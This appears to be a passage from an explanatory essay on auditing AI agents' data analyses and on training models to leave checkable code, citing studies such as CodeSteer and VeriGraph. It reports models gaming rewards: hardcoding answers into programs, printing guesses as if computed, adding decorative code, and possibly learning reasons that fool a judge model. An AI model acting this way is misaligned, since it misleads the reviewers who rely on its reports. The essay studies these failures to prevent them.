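The objection is right that a script's existence proves nothing, but some scientists do read the code. In *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), the scientists who successfully added ChatGPT's code to their notebooks all read it first, and all but one then ran it. Even a script that nobody has read yet can be useful in ways that a direct answer can't.

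A reviewer can check a random sample of the numbers whether the agent computed them directly or wrote code, but with directly computed answers she has to do each calculation from scratch. If 10% of the numbers in a long report are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one error. If 4% are wrong, as in Nguyen and Bagci's sample, the chance is 56%. Even if all 20 are correct, that rules out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. In *Counting the Bandages*, it took 140 error-free briefs to bring that limit down to 2.1%.

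Software can also test a script that no person has time to read. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, show a database query of more than 180 lines and admit that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. They partly address this by giving the agent questions for which a person has already written a correct query and comparing the results. The investigator can similarly check the script against a known answer, using an invented data file like the one for readers who can't see the patient records. If the file's drug arm has four patients, of whom two responded, one didn't and one dropped out, the script should report a response rate of 50%. A result of 67% would mean the script is leaving out the patient who dropped out.

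People can also check the code later. Ferman and Finamor mention a widely cited 2010 paper on debt and growth by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which left out some data because of a spreadsheet error. Other economists found the error after they obtained the spreadsheet. If Reinhart and Rogoff had kept only the final percentages, nobody could have traced the mistake to the missing rows.

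Auditable code doesn't help if the safety board acts on a wrong number tomorrow and nobody reads the script until next year. The report should state what people have checked, for example: "We reran the script and compared its treatment of dropouts with the protocol. No second person has read the rest of the code." The board can then decide whether to wait for a fuller review.

### What to check in one hour

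*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides an audit of scientific work into checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. A reviewer with an hour can do some of each. The steps below start with quick checks that could end the review early and leave the most time for errors those checks would miss. The times are approximate.

1. **Write down what the report should contain (5 minutes).** The reviewer does this from the protocol, before she sees the result. For the drug trial, her list would include 120 patients, 60 in each arm, and dropouts counted as non-responders. It gives her a way to notice missing items, and she can't adjust it to suit the answer.
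2. **Rerun the script (10 minutes).** She uses a new session and the original data file, and compares the file's fingerprint with the recorded one. If the script crashes or prints a different number, she sends the report back and stops.
3. **Trace the important numbers (10 minutes).** She starts with the ones that people will act on and finds each in the script's output, checking that it belongs to the right arm and measure. Then she picks a few others at random. If a model labelled any text, she also reads ten of the notes it flagged and ten that it didn't.
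4. **Read the lines that decide who and what counts (20 minutes).** These lines select patients, join tables, handle missing values, convert units and define the outcome. She compares them with the protocol and prints the number of patients before and after each step. She can skip the code that draws charts.
5. **Calculate the main result another way (10 minutes).** For the trial, she can filter the spreadsheet by arm and response and divide the counts by hand. For a larger dataset, she can do this for one hospital or one month.
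6. **Compare the conclusion with the numbers (5 minutes).** She looks for claims that go further than the analysis. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, according to Maier, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. She then writes down what she checked and what she had no time for.

A reviewer who can't read Python can ask the agent to print the patient counts and run the four-patient test file, then spend the rest of her time on the hand calculation. If she uses a model as a second reviewer, she should give it the protocol, the code and the data, and ask it for a script that tests each criticism it makes.

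Suppose the report gives a result of 23 percentage points. A reviewer reruns the script, gets 23 again, and confirms that the number matches the output file, so after 25 minutes she has found nothing wrong. Then she reads the line that converts "yes" and "no" to numbers, and she prints how many patients the averages include. The count is 108, but her list has 120 patients.

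## Training models to choose the route that can be checked

The reviewer found the 12 missing patients because the agent had left a script she could read. She can ask for a script, but if she doesn't, whether she gets one depends largely on the model's training. Developers can train models to use code more often or more sensibly, but the usual training method rewards right answers regardless of how the model reached them.

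### How models chose in 2024

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3 Sonnet, on 14 tasks that a program could solve. They compared seven existing ways of steering a model to use code or text, and none was best on every task.

GPT-4o could choose when to use a code interpreter. It multiplied small numbers in text and very large numbers with code, and got both right. It made its mistakes on numbers in between, which it often multiplied in text although they were too long for it. GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 switched to code as soon as the numbers became slightly awkward, and scored 100% at every length. The study attributes the difference to overconfidence in the larger model. In data analysis, the same habit would cause the most trouble with medium-length tables, which look short enough to count without code.

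Telling a model to use code did not reliably help. When GPT-4o had to answer only with code, its success at multiplication rose from 37% to 100%. But it solved only 5% of puzzles that involved combining numbers to make 24, compared with 23% when it had to answer in text. Many of its programs only evaluated a guess. A longer prompt, taken from the agent framework AutoGen, raised its success on these puzzles to 88%.

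Text also worked better for some tasks. On questions about dates, GPT-4o got 88% right in text and 64% with code only. On some planning tasks, the models struggled to write a correct program, and one program ran in an endless loop.

### Signals of tool need inside the model

Researchers found in 2026 that models use tools too much as well as too little. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models tools for calculation, looking up facts and running code. The tasks ranged from sums like 20 + 20 to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

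Telling the models in the prompt that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced tool calls, but not selectively. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones, even though the models gave up fewer calls on the hard tasks.

The models' internal activity was a better guide to when they needed a tool. Sun and colleagues measured this as follows:

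1. They made each model answer without tools. If it failed, they labelled the task as needing one.
2. They recorded the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, just after it had read the question and before it wrote anything.
3. They fitted a simple classifier to 900 tasks, to predict the label from those numbers.

On 2,250 new tasks, the classifier had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

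Asking the models to think aloud about whether they needed a tool worked less well. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model described tool calls but never produced a valid one. Sun and colleagues did better by using the classifier to choose the opening sentence of the reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

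*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. In 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases, four models either used a tool they didn't need or didn't use one they needed.

In these studies, a model needs a tool if it would get the answer wrong without one. But an investigator may need a script even when the model would get the answer right. A current model might count the trial's 120 patients correctly, and the classifier would then advise it to answer directly. A classifier for scientific work would instead need labels that mark whether anyone will rely on the answer, which the question alone may not reveal.

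### Imitation and preference training in CodeSteer

The simplest way to change a model's choices is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good examples and train the model to imitate them. As Payoungkhamdee and colleagues explain, the examples for code include the interpreter's output, but the training scores only the text and code that the model has to write. The model therefore doesn't learn to write the interpreter's output itself.

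Yongchao Chen, first author of the 2024 study, later led two projects that train models to choose between code and text. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to guide a large one, GPT-4o. After each attempt, the small model reads GPT-4o's answer and prompts it to use code, use text, improve its program or stop. To make the training examples, they used GPT-4o in both roles, with hints, and kept 12,000 runs that ended in a correct answer.

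A model trained only by imitation can't always learn which choice was better. One run may go straight to code, while another tries text first and then switches to code. If both end with the right answer, the model learns to imitate both. Preference training addresses this by showing the model pairs of choices and making the better one more likely.

CodeSteer ranks the choices by score. A right answer in round *i* scores 15 − *i* and a wrong one scores −*i*, so being right in round 1 scores 14 and being right in round 4 scores 11. A choice in an earlier round gets the average score of its continuations. The training used 5,500 pairs, each with at least one positive score. Without that condition, the guide might have learned to give up early, because failing in round 2 scores −2 while failing in round 5 scores −5.

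Chen and colleagues tested the system on 37 puzzles and reasoning tasks, and scaled each score by the best result on that task:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o with OpenAI's code interpreter | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o with the guide, after imitation | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o with the guide, after imitation and preference training | 86.4 |

On the nine tasks left out of training, the fully trained guide raised GPT-4o's score from 34.5 to 81.3. It also worked with models it had not trained with, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on five tasks from 29.1 to 92.0. A laboratory that can't retrain a commercial model could therefore train a small guide for it.

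A short rule-based program helped the guide by checking GPT-4o's code for loops, searches and similar operations. Chen and colleagues added it because GPT-4o often wrote programs with the answer already typed in. Without this checker, the average score was 77.3. The preference score favours code only when it leads to more right answers or reaches them in fewer rounds, regardless of whether a person can check the answer.

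### Reinforcement learning in R1-Code-Interpreter

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, software scores each attempt, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

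A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, used this method after imitation of 6,500 examples from GPT-4o. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 107 reasoning and planning tasks and tested them on 37 others. A right answer earned 1 point. The correct format added 0.1, a wrong format cost 0.1, and taking more than six turns cost another 0.1. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, improved as follows:

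| Stage | Accuracy on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 44.1% |
| Untrained, with an interpreter | 44.4% |
| After imitation | 60.1% |
| After imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.6% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning in stages | 72.4% |

GPT-4o with its own interpreter scored 70.9%. The Qwen model gained almost nothing from an interpreter until it was trained to use one.

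Ordinary reinforcement learning added little because many problems were too easy or too hard. If the model's five attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated each problem's success rate *p* from 20 attempts and scored its usefulness as 4*p*(1 − *p*). A problem the model solves half the time scores 1, and one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.36. They started training with the highest-scoring problems and added the others in stages.

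The trained model also checked its own answers with code more often, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. In one puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, its first search ran out of time. It wrote a faster search that found a solution, then wrote a separate program to test the moves. A reviewer could rerun that test. But the model probably learned to write such tests because they led to more right answers, and further training might remove them if they stopped helping.

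### Why a reward for right answers ignores how the model got them

A reward that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues use a simple version, with 1 for an answer that matches the reference and −1 for any other. Suppose a model in training makes four attempts at the drug trial question, where the right answer is 15 percentage points:

| What the model does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
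|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a script that follows the protocol | 15 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Counts the rows itself and leaves no script | 15 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Guesses 15, then runs `print(0.15)` | 15 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Writes a script that skips the dropouts | 23 | −1 | −1.73 |

The training reinforces the guess exactly as much as the correct script. It also discourages the faulty script more strongly than it encourages the correct one, even though a reviewer could fix the faulty script by changing one line.

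Over many problems, an outcome reward favours code wherever code is right more often. That may be enough to teach a model to write code for tables with thousands of rows. But when a table is small enough for the model to count accurately itself, the reward gives it no incentive to write a script that can be checked.

### When every tool call costs points

Tool calls take time and money, so some developers subtract points for them. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and running a script costs *c*. Code then has the higher average reward only if

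accuracy with code − accuracy without code > *c*/2.

With a penalty of 0.1 for running code, code must be at least 5 percentage points more accurate to be worth running. If the model is right 97% of the time directly and 99% with code, training will push it to answer directly. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves a general version of this for tools that examine video. If no tool improves accuracy by more than a threshold that depends on the penalty, answering directly gets a higher reward on average than using any tool.

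The effect gets worse as models improve, because they gain less accuracy from code. In *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026), which includes checks of product prices against a budget, code added 42 points for GPT-4o mini but only 2 to 5 for the two models that already calculated correctly and rarely raised false alarms. A penalty that left the weaker model using code could discourage the stronger ones from using it. Their direct answers would usually be right, but a reviewer would have no script to check.

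*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool calls early in training may also stop a model from trying tools often enough to learn when they help. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) avoids some of this by penalizing only the calls that GPT-5 Nano labels unnecessary. However, a call counts as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it, so a script for 120 patients might be penalized. A developer who wants auditable results should exempt any call that produces a number in the report from the penalty.

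### VeriGraph's evidence graph

Jin and colleagues designed VeriGraph to reward the record as well as the answer. While the agent analyses the data in Python, it builds an evidence graph, a network that shows where each statement came from. Some nodes in the graph are data, such as files and Python variables, and others are claims in ordinary language. Three operations add to the graph:

- **Computation.** When code runs, the harness automatically links each new variable to the variables it came from.
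- **`bind`.** The agent attaches a claim to a variable that already exists.
- **`infer`.** The agent derives a new claim from earlier claims and gives its reason.

For the drug trial, the agent might write this:

```python
trial = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")
trial["responded"] = trial["response"] == "yes"
rates = trial.groupby("arm")["responded"].mean()
drug, placebo = rates["drug"], rates["placebo"]
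gap = drug - placebo

c1 = bind(drug, "45% of the drug arm responded")
c2 = bind(placebo, "30% of the placebo arm responded")
c3 = bind(gap, "The difference is 15 percentage points")
c4 = infer([c1, c2], "45% is more than 30%",
           "The response rate was higher on the drug")
submit_answer([c3, c4])
```

The resulting graph has these links:

| Node | Comes from | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| `trial` | `trial.csv` | Computation |
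| `rates` | `trial` | Computation |
| `drug` and `placebo` | `rates` | Computation |
| `gap` | `drug` and `placebo` | Computation |
| Claim `c1`, drug arm's rate | `drug` | `bind` |
| Claim `c2`, placebo arm's rate | `placebo` | `bind` |
| Claim `c3`, difference | `gap` | `bind` |
| Claim `c4`, higher rate on the drug | `c1` and `c2` | `infer` |

The last line of the code submits two claims as the answer. The software then follows the links backwards and keeps only the nodes that support those claims, which here means all of them. If the agent had also calculated the patients' average age, the software would remove that variable. A reviewer can trace "15 percentage points" back to `gap`, then to the two rates and the original file.

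`bind` checks that the variable exists but not that the sentence describes it correctly. The agent could attach "45% of the placebo arm responded" to `drug`, and the software would accept it. The script that skips dropouts would also produce a fully connected graph, with 23 percentage points at the end. The graph helps by showing a reviewer which link to inspect.

### A reward with three parts

An agent can learn to build such graphs from examples, but an outcome reward would not tell it whether a graph was any good. VeriGraph's reward adds two more parts:

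*R* = *R*<sub>process</sub> + *R*<sub>infer</sub> + *R*<sub>outcome</sub>

- *R*<sub>process</sub> is the share of the agent's steps in which the code ran without an error.
- *R*<sub>infer</sub> is the average verdict on the agent's `infer` steps. Another model gives 1 if the conclusion follows from the earlier claims and −0.5 if it doesn't. With no such steps, this part is 0.
- *R*<sub>outcome</sub> is a language model's score for the answer and its supporting graph, divided by the maximum score. It is 0 if the agent never submits an answer.

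Suppose the agent's first script crashes and its second works, so *R*<sub>process</sub> is 1/2. The verifier accepts its one inference, which earns 1 point, and the judge scores the answer 9 out of 10. The total is 0.5 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.4.

Suppose the agent guesses the answer, types `gap = 0.15` and binds a claim to it. The code runs, which earns 1 point, and there is no inference, which contributes 0. If the judge scores only the answer, the total is 2.0. If it detects that nothing connects `gap` to the trial data and gives 3 out of 10, the total is 1.3. The formula has no separate term for whether a number traces back to the raw data, so any penalty depends on the judge detecting the problem.

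Adding the parts also lets a single trivial inference fully make up for a wrong answer. An agent that runs clean code, makes one valid inference and gets the answer completely wrong can earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the same as an agent that runs clean code and gets the answer right without using `infer` (1 + 0 + 1 = 2).

### What happened without the extra rewards

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 36,000 examples from a stronger model, some teaching one operation at a time and others showing complete analyses. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each problem. To find out which parts of the training mattered, they removed some and measured the average score on four data-analysis benchmarks (the overall score) and the share of claims in the answers that a model judge could support from the agent's record (the grounding rate).

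| Training | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.42 | 85.29% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward only | 65.35 | 76.46% |
| Imitation, then the full reward | 73.68 | 87.61% |

The outcome reward made the agent's claims harder to trace, which fits the argument that such a reward does not depend on the record. It also lowered the overall score, which is more surprising because the reward was for good answers. The score rose from 62.40 to 65.52 on DSBench, which has large groups of related tables, but fell from 71.85 to 64.62 on the small tables of TableBench. Jin and colleagues conclude that rewards for final answers can work against good evidence. That explains the fall in grounding better than the fall in accuracy. Some of the difference could also be chance, since there is only one result for each kind of training.

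Most of the improvement in grounding seems to have come from imitation. Before this training, Qwen3-8B had a grounding rate of 59.52% as an ordinary Python agent. The examples and the new operations together raised it to 85.29%, and the full reward added only another 2.3 points. Claude Opus 4.5, also as an ordinary Python agent, scored 73.22 overall, almost the same as the finished system, but its grounding rate was 73.57%. The comparison may favor VeriGraph somewhat, because its record already consists of separate claims and links, and the judge looks for support claim by claim.

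Grounding is a poor target by itself. One variant, whose imitation stage included examples of single operations but no complete analyses, had the highest grounding rate (95.01%) but by far the lowest overall score (37.78). It scored only 6.22 on TableBench. An agent like this might report that the trial had 120 patients and correctly link that claim to the data file, but never compare the two arms.

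### Code that only decorates the answer

If training rewards a model for including code, the model can earn the reward with useless code, such as the program that prints a guess. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) found that several trained systems ran code but still reached a large share of their final answers by reasoning in words. Rerunning that code may confirm some intermediate steps without testing the answer. The paper's system, THINC, allows no prose between blocks of code, so its final answer has to come from the interpreter. This works well for mathematics problems but would be a poor fit for the clinic notes.

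A more general test is the one that Linghu and Wang used, which is to rerun the program on changed data. Suppose the trainer changes one drug patient's response from "yes" to "no". The right difference is now 26/60 − 18/60, or 13.3 percentage points:

| Program | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | 0.15 | 0.133 |
| Prints a guess | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Skips the dropouts | 0.23 | 0.21 |

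The program that prints a guess fails because its output stays the same when the file changes. The output of the program that skips dropouts changes, but it fails if developers compare it with the correct answer for the new file. They can generate many such files with known answers for training. The test doesn't need a language model as a judge, and a model can't pass it just by running more code, as it could if the test counted tool calls.

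### Needless calls and unstable training

Rewarding a model for using tools can also produce calls that add nothing. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) gave a model an extra 0.1 points when it used an image tool and answered correctly. The model used the tool more often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but also on questions it could already answer, where a call could only make the answer worse.

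In *AIR*, Han, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use Python on mathematics problems with images. The share of answers that used code rose from roughly 10% to 70%, but average accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. They call this a poor trade-off. Someone who has to check the answers might still accept it, provided the code produced those answers.

How often a model uses code also depends on how developers award the bonus. Han and colleagues' model never used code with no bonus for it, and rarely did with a bonus only for right answers. It used code regularly with a bonus for code that ran, whether or not the answer was right. This seems to conflict with the image-tool experiment, in which a bonus for right answers greatly increased tool use. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, and the two models may have started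 with different habits.

Using code too often can make training fail. When nearly every output in Han and colleagues' experiment used code, the outputs became steadily more random, and training collapsed after about 750 steps. They prevented this by giving the bonus only while the share of attempts that used code stayed within set limits.

Other training runs have failed for different reasons. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), a small Qwen model's tool calls stopped working because they were malformed, some of them empty, though the model had not fully lost the ability to use tools. Training it on examples beforehand made the process stable, but another small model still sometimes collapsed. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) instead traces collapses to how training divides credit among an agent's steps. All three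 studies used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Relying on a model as judge

VeriGraph depends on language models to approve inferences, grade answers and measure grounding. This is riskier in training than in evaluation. If a judge sometimes accepts a plausible but invalid reason, an evaluation will misgrade a few answers, but training rewards the agent each time this happens, so the agent can learn to write invalid reasons that the judge accepts.

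Jin and colleagues compared verdicts from different judge models, which can reveal the quirks of a single judge but not mistakes that all the judges make. Developers can reduce the problem by using software instead of judges wherever software can do the test. Software can rerun the code, change the data and check that a number comes from the program's output. A judge is still necessary for a claim such as "the drug works better in older patients", and people should regularly check a sample of its verdicts.

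### When the direct route deserves the reward

Rewarding models for writing code would train them to use the wrong method on questions that need reading. For the rash count, it would favour a keyword search over reading the notes and saving the labels. The reward should therefore accept saved labels as a checkable record or, when the answer is a single fact, a quotation with its location. A quick question needs no record if nobody will rely on the answer.

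These cases suggest adding a bonus for checkability only when the answer is right, so that a tidy record can never make up for a wrong answer. A wrong answer could score 0, a right answer 1, and a right answer with a suitable record 1.2. For a calculation, a suitable record would be a script that passes the changed-data test. In the four attempts at the drug trial question, the correct script would then have an advantage of 0.85, while the direct count and the printed guess would each have 0.43. Han and colleagues' results suggest that such a bonus may not be enough to get a model to start producing suitable records, so the model should first learn to do so from examples. This design is only a sketch, and a developer would need to test it against VeriGraph's three-part reward.

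Most laboratories will use a model someone else trained, but they can apply the same standard in the harness. The harness can send back any calculated number that comes without a script, and run each script on a small changed file before accepting the result. As with PaperAnchor, these checks should run automatically.
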